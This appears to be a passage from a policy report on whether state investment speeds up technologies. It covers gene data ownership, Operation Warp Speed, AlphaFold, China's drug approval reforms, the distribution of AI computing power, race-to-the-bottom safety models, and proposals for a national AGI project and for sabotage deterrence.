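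The foundation of Life Technologies, a company that makes sequencing equipment, sponsored the study. In 2013 Battelle raised its estimate to $965 billion, or $178 for each public dollar, according to The Scientist, and critics made much the same objections. Neither version estimates when genomics would have developed without the project. The genome was very valuable, as Weinberg agreed, but these figures cannot establish its value.

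### What private ownership of the data cost

The public project required its laboratories to post sequences online within 24 hours. Celera charged drug companies $5 million to $15 million a year for access to its data, and anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) used this difference to measure how ownership affects later research.

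The private company Celera sequenced 1,682 of the 27,882 human genes in Heidi Williams's data before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. Celera controlled each of them for up to two years, until the public project sequenced the gene again and released the sequence. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests for 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

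Some of that gap existed because the public project had targeted genes with known medical importance first. Williams therefore also followed individual genes over time, and found that research on a gene increased in the first year after it became free and stayed higher. She then compared 1,047 Celera genes released in 2002 with 635 released in 2003. The two groups had looked equally promising beforehand, but the later one was still behind in 2008. She concludes that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 per cent.

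The results are consistent with each extra year of private control costing a full year of research on that gene. Celera held 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two. Spread over all the genes, the average loss was:

(1,047 × 1 + 635 × 2) / 27,882 ≈ 0.08 years, or one month

If Celera's entry meant that the average gene was sequenced more than a month sooner, the race probably sped up research overall despite Celera's restrictions on its data. Williams did not estimate that benefit. She suggests that a government could have had both faster sequencing and open access by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

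Her result does not apply to every form of ownership. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and found that the patents had no important effect on later research. This may be because a patent application makes the sequence public, whereas Celera's contracts restricted how people could use the data. For a national AI or biotechnology project, the rules on access to data may therefore matter more than whether participants can take out patents.

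### Operation Warp Speed

The American government started Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get COVID-19 vaccines sooner. It aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The programme supported six vaccines, two for each of three technologies, so one failure would not stop the effort.

Vaccine development is normally slow partly because companies wait for good results before they spend more. A company tests a vaccine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then tens of thousands, and usually studies each set of results before paying for the next stage. It builds most of its production capacity only when the vaccine looks likely to succeed. This protects the company's money but adds months or years.

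Operation Warp Speed removed much of that waiting by moving the financial risk to taxpayers:

- Advance purchases. In July and August 2020 the government ordered 100 million doses each from Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, before any of them had shown that their vaccine worked.
- Overlapping trials. Companies planned and began large trials while they were still collecting results from smaller ones. The government paid for much of this work at several companies, and NIH research networks helped to find volunteers.
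- Production at risk. Factories made doses during the trials. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have paid for doses that nobody could use.

The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates American medicines, also reviewed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. It authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, three weeks after the company applied, and Moderna's a week later.

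Money could not remove every delay. A vaccine trial has to continue until enough volunteers catch the disease to show a difference between the vaccine and the placebo. Pfizer got its final result after 170 cases among about 43,000 people, and those cases came quickly because the virus was spreading so fast. A trial for a rare disease would take much longer on the same budget. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose, and extra spending could not shorten that wait.

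The companies also started with much of the science already done. NIH scientists and university researchers had worked out how to hold the spike protein of a related coronavirus in the right shape for a vaccine. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, partly with NIH money, had learned how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions, so that it caused less inflammation. Moderna had received military research money in 2013. Lalani and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, traced $31.9 billion of American public money in these vaccines, of which $337 million was invested before the pandemic. Most of the rest bought doses. The pre-pandemic money, about 1 per cent of the total, may have saved more time than any other part, because without it there would have been no good design to test in trials.

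### How much time Warp Speed saved

Before 2020, the fastest vaccine development was for mumps, which took about four years in the 1960s. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed a Covid-19 vaccine within 11 months of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The US programme Operation Warp Speed cannot account for all of the difference, because Moderna and BioNTech had both begun testing their vaccines on people before it existed.

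Pfizer is the best available comparison because it took no federal money for development. On 22 July 2020 it signed a $1.95 billion order under which the government would pay only for authorised vaccine. Five days later, Pfizer and Moderna, which received almost $1 billion in federal development money, both began their large trials, and Pfizer finished first. This suggests that federal development money had little effect on when the first vaccine arrived.

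But Pfizer was a rich company with factories and trial staff, while Moderna had never brought a product to market. BioNTech also received up to €375 million from the German government, and both companies built on public research, so Pfizer's success does not show what firms can do without the state. It better supports the view that a large firm with a promising design needs a customer more than a grant, though even the customer's importance is uncertain, because Pfizer must have planned its trial well before it had the order.

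The programme probably saved more time on the second vaccine and on the supply of doses. Lonza, a contractor, planned to make its first American batches of Moderna's vaccine in July 2020, and Moderna announced its first trial results in mid-November. If Moderna had waited for those results before starting production, its doses would have come about four months later. On the separate question of expanding capacity, Castillo and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that adding enough capacity to vaccinate another billion people a year would bring forward the end of worldwide mass vaccination by more than four months.

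The programme probably made large numbers of doses available several months sooner, and the first American vaccine a few weeks sooner at most, perhaps no sooner at all. The pandemic was killing thousands of Americans a day, so those months were worth far more than the programme cost.

Vaccine supply remained a problem. By the end of January 2021 companies had released about 64 million doses, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The government had given its other vaccine makers priority for scarce materials, and Pfizer had trouble getting some of what it needed. In December 2020 the government agreed to help Pfizer too, as part of a second order. Priority ratings can therefore leave a successful competitor short of materials, and a similar rating for AI chips would carry the same risk.

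Like the Manhattan Project, Operation Warp Speed had a clear goal, a government customer and much existing science to build on. Paying for production before a product is known to work is effective when there is already a promising candidate to manufacture. HIV had no such candidate, and decades of public funding have not produced a vaccine.

### How public data made AlphaFold possible

Sharing data can speed up a technology that did not exist when scientists collected the data. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, began in 1971 with seven structures. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, early contributors could keep some of their data private for up to four years after publishing a paper about it. Journals and research funders later required scientists to release the structures on publication.

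By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures. Scientists had worked out most of them by experiments that could take months or years, such as firing X-rays at protein crystals. The archive's American managers have estimated the average cost of a structure at around $100,000, so replacing all of them would have cost about $17 billion.

Google's AI company DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The system also compares the sequence with sequences of related proteins in other species, many of which came from public genome projects. In 2020 it did far better than other entrants in CASP, a contest that tests predictions against unpublished structures. The contest has run every two years since 1994, with NIH support. In 2022 DeepMind and a European public laboratory released predictions for over 200 million proteins.

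DeepMind trained the system on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks. The computing was therefore cheap, while the data was very expensive. The reverse is usually true for companies that train language models on internet text. No company would have spent $17 billion on protein structures in the hope that somebody would invent a suitable AI method.

The public data alone were not enough, since academic groups had the same archive but did not achieve the result first. DeepMind contributed new methods and a large team of engineers. The governments that paid for the structures were not planning to train AI, so AlphaFold is not a success for any national AI strategy. But it suggests that such a strategy could usefully fund careful measurements in a standard format, open access, and an independent test of whether predictions are right. The RNA database that the Genesis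 Mission is helping to expand follows roughly this approach.

AlphaFold has saved biologists a lot of laboratory work, but predicting a protein's shape is an early step in developing a medicine. A drug still has to go through years of trials, and a government can cut some of that time more easily by changing its rules than by funding new technology.

### China's rise in drug development

China did change its rules for drug approval, starting in 2015, the year it announced Made in China 2025. The regulator had a backlog of more than 20,000 applications. It hired more reviewers and gave priority to new medicines. In 2017 China's regulator joined the international body that sets common standards for drug testing. From 2018 a company could begin a trial if the regulator raised no objection within 60 working days. Before that, companies had often waited more than a year for permission.

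The number of new drugs entering development then rose sharply. According to the data company GlobalData, China registered more than 7,100 clinical trials in 2024, compared with about 6,000 in the United States. A small local trial counts the same as a large international one in these figures, so they measure how active Chinese developers are but not how good their drugs are.

Licensing deals are better evidence of quality, because foreign buyers have no reason to help China meet a target and risk their own money on drugs they believe will sell. Blaugher and colleagues cite a June 2025 forecast by the investment bank Stifel that 37 per cent of the molecules that large drug companies licensed that year would come from China.

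The official targets give a more mixed picture:

| Target for 2025 | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 new Chinese drugs approved abroad | 7 approved in the United States since 2019 | Yes |
| 20–30 innovative drugs in commercial production | 26 approved in China in 2022 alone | Yes |
| 70 per cent of hospitals' high-value devices made in China | 52 per cent for life support, 46 per cent for laboratory diagnostics, 26 per cent for imaging | No |
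| 80 per cent of core device components made in China | Foreign firms still the only suppliers of many parts | No |
| 5–10 internationally known device brands | At least six with large foreign sales | Yes |

The target for innovative drugs was easy. China approved three in 2015 and four in 2016. At four a year after that, the total would have reached 31 by the end of 2022. The target for foreign approvals was harder, because no drug discovered in China had won American approval before 2019.

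Much of the progress is still catch-up, as many Chinese companies develop better or cheaper versions of drugs that act on targets other scientists found. In 2023 China approved five home-grown drugs that were the first of their kind, compared with two in all the years before 2013. Five is a real improvement but still a small number for such a large industry.

### Money or rules

Blaugher and colleagues credit state support as well as the approval reforms. Chinese governments gave biotechnology firms subsidies and research grants, and built laboratories, research clusters and a national gene bank. The researchers also note that the growing industry attracted scientists trained abroad, who returned to build companies such as BGI, WuXi AppTec and BeiGene.

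Those three companies date from 1999, 2000 and 2010, before Made in China 2025 began, so it cannot explain why their founders started them. Earlier government efforts to bring scientists home may have helped, but so did a growing market and the chance to run a company. Running one became easier in 2018, when the Hong Kong stock exchange began to let biotechnology firms without revenue sell shares.

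The reforms and the industrial plan began in the same year, so comparing drug development before and after 2015 cannot separate their effects. Comparing drugs with medical devices offers a rough test. Chinese device makers had generous financial support and rules that favoured them in hospital purchasing, but they missed two of their three targets. Drug developers, who had financial support and much faster approval, met both of theirs. The test is weak because device makers also depended on foreign parts and faced strong foreign brands. In CT scanners, for example, three Western companies still had 63 per cent of the Chinese market in 2022, down from 87 per cent in 2015.

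The reforms probably did more than the subsidies to change the timing. A company that waits three months for permission instead of 15 starts its trial a year sooner, whatever its budget, and the change helps every company without officials choosing among them. But faster approval would have achieved little in a country with few laboratories or trained biologists, and public money had helped to provide both over decades.

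Not every country could save as much time by copying China. An American company can usually begin a first trial 30 days after applying, so China was mostly removing a delay that the United States did not have. The benefit to the rest of the world depends on whether Chinese developers add new drugs or only take business from others. Patients gain little time if a drug company licenses a Chinese molecule instead of a similar one from Boston, but they gain more if quick, cheap trials in China show sooner which ideas work.

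### America's biotechnology strategy

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to advise it on competition in biotechnology. In its April 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, the commission warned that China was pulling ahead and that the United States had about three years to respond. It proposed spending at least $15 billion over five years and creating a White House coordination office.

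The commission also wanted simpler rules for biotechnology products, an investment fund for start-ups, shared plants where firms could test production methods, and large, well-organised biological datasets for training AI. It wanted the military to promise to buy some products in advance. These proposals have some support in the record. The proposed datasets would resemble the Protein Data Bank, and advance purchases worked for vaccines. But the government knew exactly what it wanted from a COVID-19 vaccine, and it will be harder to write a contract for a biological material that nobody has made yet.

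Funding for the new programmes averages $3 billion a year, while the NIH spends more than $45 billion. If Congress paid for them by cutting the NIH, the country could easily lose more research than it gained.

Congress has acted mainly on defence. The annual defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025 included several of the commission's military proposals, such as a Defense Department office to manage biotechnology, but did not provide the $15 billion. A separate bill to create the White House coordination office had not passed by the end of that year.

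The same act included a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which will restrict federal agencies' purchases from certain Chinese biotechnology companies and from contractors that use them for government work. This may make American supply chains safer, but it could also slow American drug developers that have relied on Chinese contractors for quick, cheap laboratory work and would need time to replace them.

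## Which countries and firms gain from state investment

A state programme can change who profits from a technology, or who controls it, without changing when it arrives. In AI, such a change is easiest to look for in computing power, although the results depend on whether one counts chips by location, owner or user.

### Who holds the computing power

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered public information on about 500 large AI systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the systems' combined performance and China had 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent, up from less than 40 per cent in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to 15 per cent. But the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and governments publish more about their systems than companies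 do, so the real public share is probably smaller.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* more recently used customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

China's share is lower when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, when Google alone had about 25 per cent. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate were roughly a third of China's computing power. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts at about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026. If 10 per cent of the world's AI computing is inside China and Chinese companies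 rent a fifth of what they use from abroad, they use about 12.5 per cent in all. Two separate methods in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave an April estimate equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, but the writers trusted it only to within an order of magnitude.

Europe hosts many more AI data centres than its companies own. In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI Compute Sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish between where AI chips are located, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They surveyed nine cloud companies with about 70 per cent of the world market. These companies had AI chips in 132 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, of which 27 were in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost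 entirely excluded* reports that European companies ran only six of the 132. The EU's total is close to that of the United States only because small and huge regions count equally. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share below 5 per cent when measured by performance.

| What the count covers | United States | China | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | At least four-fifths of capacity |
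| Where AI computing power went, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Who owns or rents the chips |
| Owners of AI chips, end of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad |
| Nationality of the companies running 132 cloud regions | 87 regions | 39 regions | The size of each region, smaller local providers |

Ownership matters partly because a government can give orders to its own companies wherever they operate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* estimates that American companies operate 48 per cent of the data centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment. If the same share held for AI chips, American law could apply to about 85 per cent of the world's AI computing, which is the 72 per cent in the United States plus nearly half of the rest.

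These counts do not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. The Chinese share belongs to companies based in China, whether or not the state owns those companies. Revenue is a more direct measure of who is gaining so far. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

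### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Computing power does more for a country if the whole economy can use it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained power by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, whether or not they invented them. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses in many industries and leads to further inventions. Spreading one takes decades and many ordinary engineers, so Ding thinks broad technical education matters more than a few elite laboratories.

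He tests this against an older theory, that countries rise by dominating new, fast-growing industries. If the older theory is right, the rising country should lead in invention, and its gains should come early and from a few industries. If Ding is right, the gains should come later, from many industries, in the country that adopts the technology most widely. He compares the theories in three periods:

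- Britain, from the late eighteenth century to about 1840. Cotton was the most famous new industry, but Ding gives more weight to the gradual spread of iron machinery through many trades. Britain had no great advantage in science, but it had a large supply of skilled mechanics.
- The United States, from 1870 to 1914. German companies dominated synthetic dyes and other chemicals. American factories made wider use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, with help from new engineering colleges, and the United States overtook Britain.
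- Japan, from 1960 to 2000. Japanese companies took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics. But computers spread further through the American economy, where universities trained far more software engineers, and Japan never overtook the United States.

On this view, the VLSI project helped Japan win an industry that mattered less than it seemed at the time. China's AI Plus policy looks like a better idea, though Ding has also found that China ranks much higher on measures of innovation than of adoption.

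Ding's evidence is limited to three cases, and he identified the important technology in each with hindsight. The Japanese case also does not clearly distinguish between the theories, because American companies invented much of the computer technology that their customers adopted. A country can spread a foreign technology only if foreigners will sell it, and export controls have made that less certain for AI.

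AI might also break the historical pattern by doing research itself. Suppose algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year in two countries and one country is six months ahead. Its algorithms are √3.5, or about 1.9, times as efficient as the other's. If automated research raised the pace to 100-fold a year, a six-month lead would make them ten times as efficient. The leader might then be able to disable its rival's programme before the rival caught up, in which case slower adoption across the leader's economy would hardly matter. AI that can do office work unaided might need fewer engineers to install it, which would weaken Ding's case for education.

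A short lead can be decisive in this way only if the acceleration lasts, the rival fails to copy or steal the new methods, and the leader turns better software into military or economic power within months. Nobody has shown that all three will happen, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Ding's theory therefore seems the better guide for now, but it is least reliable in the situation that worries supporters of a crash programme.

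### When rivals trade safety for speed

A government that thinks a short lead could be decisive has a reason to take risks to get one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI. The AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

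Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It will do so if a risky win is worth more to it than the leader's safer one:

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

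Races with more teams are usually closer. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity (e = 1), going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety could put it ahead.

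State programmes can raise or lower the risk. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a Chinese developer has 0.5. The enmity between the American companies is 0.5, and the enmity between each of them and the Chinese developer is 1.

| Situation | Lead that limits safety | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American companies compete | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% |
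| The government merges them | 0.4 | 1 | 60% |
| China responds and raises its capability to 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 80% |

Pooling the American companies makes the race safer until China's response cancels the benefit. China could plausibly respond this way, since the United States and Britain both started their own computing programmes after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project. A programme can also reduce safety by starting a race, because a team with no rivals in this model has no reason to cut safety.

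The percentages are only illustrations, and the model leaves out several things. Some safety work also improves the product, so it need not slow a company down. Real developers release many AI systems and can learn from small accidents. They also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a team that thinks the danger is slight will take more risk than the model predicts. Governments can make agreements and check that they are kept, which the teams in the model cannot do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners. The model supports this only if the leader uses its lead for safety and its rivals do not catch up.

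### One national project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought weighed up merging Western AGI projects into one. A single project would end the race among Western companies and might have a longer lead over China, which it could use to work on safety. But China might see the project as a bid for dominance and speed up. The project could also move more slowly than separate companies would, because it would have no Western competitors.

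They found the effect on security unclear as well. A government could protect one project better than several, and thieves would have fewer places to attack. But a single project would hold everything worth stealing, so foreign spies would try harder.

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger, mainly because they worry it would concentrate power, though they call the overall question very uncertain. When several companies have similar models, customers can go elsewhere, and no company or official can easily use the best AI against everyone else. With a single merged project, a few people might control a technology that could replace many of the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation governments now need.

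Their argument is persuasive partly because a government can get some of the benefits without merging any companies. It can set the same security and testing rules for every developer, so that developers would gain less by cutting corners. If that failed, it could still merge the companies later, while a single powerful project would be hard to break up. However, common rules would not restrain foreign developers, and officials might merge the companies too late to use the lead.

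### Whether rivals would let a project finish

Foreign governments might try to stop a national project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A state would have reason to sabotage a rival close to superintelligence because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. The state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and eventually bomb the data centres.

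Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think that it already discourages all-out bids for dominance, and that governments should make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI partly because its data centre would be too large to hide.

Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford points out that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but officials may not know which training run is dangerous. They could attack too early, over a harmless project, or too late. Sabotage may also only delay the victim, which can rebuild and keep its algorithms, and bombing another country's data centres could start a war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our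 Best Option* (2025) that the alternatives are worse.

The threat affects timing even if it is far from certain. A large American data centre takes about two years to build, so one successful strike could cancel the two-year gain that Berg and Ho estimated. Spreading a project over many sites would reduce that risk. Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf shows that states will attack data centres during a war, but not that they would start a war over AI.

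### Who owns what the public paid for

In the United States, an organisation that makes an invention with federal research money can usually keep the patent. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 gave this right to universities and small firms. The government keeps a free licence for its own use. It can also require the owner to license the patent to others if the invention does not reach the public, but it never used that power in the law's first four decades.

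The public's direct share of sales can be very small. In late 2022, Moderna agreed to pay the NIH $400 million for using the agency's method of stabilising the spike protein. That was about 1 per cent of the roughly $36 billion its vaccine had brought in over two years. But the government achieved its aim in funding the work, which was to get a vaccine, and a larger royalty might have discouraged companies from using the method.

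State equity in AI developers would give the public a larger direct share of the gains. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, discusses the idea in an essay for The Wire China. American officials have reportedly talked to OpenAI and other developers about buying stakes. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders like the idea of a public fund that would share AI's profits with citizens, and OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar proposals. Such a fund would be most useful if AI shifted a lot of income from wages to profits.

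Zhang also warns that a government that owns part of an AI company may hesitate to regulate it and may feel obliged to rescue it if it fails. Giving the shares to an independent fund with no voting rights would help, but the treasury would still lose money whenever a safety rule lowered the share price.

The financial gain may also be smaller than it looks. The US government already takes 21 per cent of companies' taxable profits, which is like owning a fifth of each company without a vote. If it buys shares at the market price, it comes out ahead only when the company does better than other investors expected. Getting shares below that price takes money from the existing owners, who may invest less if they expect it to happen again.

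The case for state equity is stronger in countries that cannot tax the AI companies whose products they use. Their governments could buy shares in foreign developers, as the Gulf states have done, and collect some of the profits, but they would have little say over what the companies built.

China's national AI fund was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek this year. Zhang thinks the aim is to tie DeepSeek's models more closely to Chinese chips, which would give developers who use the models a reason to buy the chips too. She considers this more sophisticated than backing a national champion. But DeepSeek was already working with Huawei, so it is unclear how much the state's money would change.

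### Trading one foreign supplier for another

A country can pay for its own data centre and still rely on foreign companies for almost everything inside it. Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and others now sell "sovereign" AI services to governments. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services give buyers more control over where their data and models are, but often change how buyers depend on the sellers without reducing that dependence.

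Hosting a foreign company's data centre still gives a government some influence. It can tax and inspect the site, or insist on local partners, and the company cannot easily move once it has built there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing would give a country bargaining power if it could credibly threaten to switch that computing off.

China has spent more than any other country on replacing foreign suppliers, but it remains exposed to supply shocks. Epoch AI estimates that such shocks in semiconductors would affect China 2.7 times as much as the United States. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

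Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting chips abroad, especially in Malaysia, but that leaves them dependent on American permission. On 19 November 2026 the US government began to require a licence for supplying chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule exempts computing used solely for commercial recommendation systems. ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10 per cent of China's rented computing that the rule stops, China's frontier computing will be a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. If officials enforced the rule well enough to stop 30 per cent, it would change the gap between the two countries by more than the 2.5 months that an extra $244 billion a year might save. It would do this at very little public cost, but by slowing China down.

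Most governments lack that kind of control over anyone else's supply. Brookings (2026) advises them to aim for "managed interdependence", which means finding out where they depend on other countries, buying from several suppliers and adopting technical standards that make switching easier. This is much cheaper than making everything at home. But buying AI chips from several suppliers offers limited protection when nearly all of them rely on TSMC.
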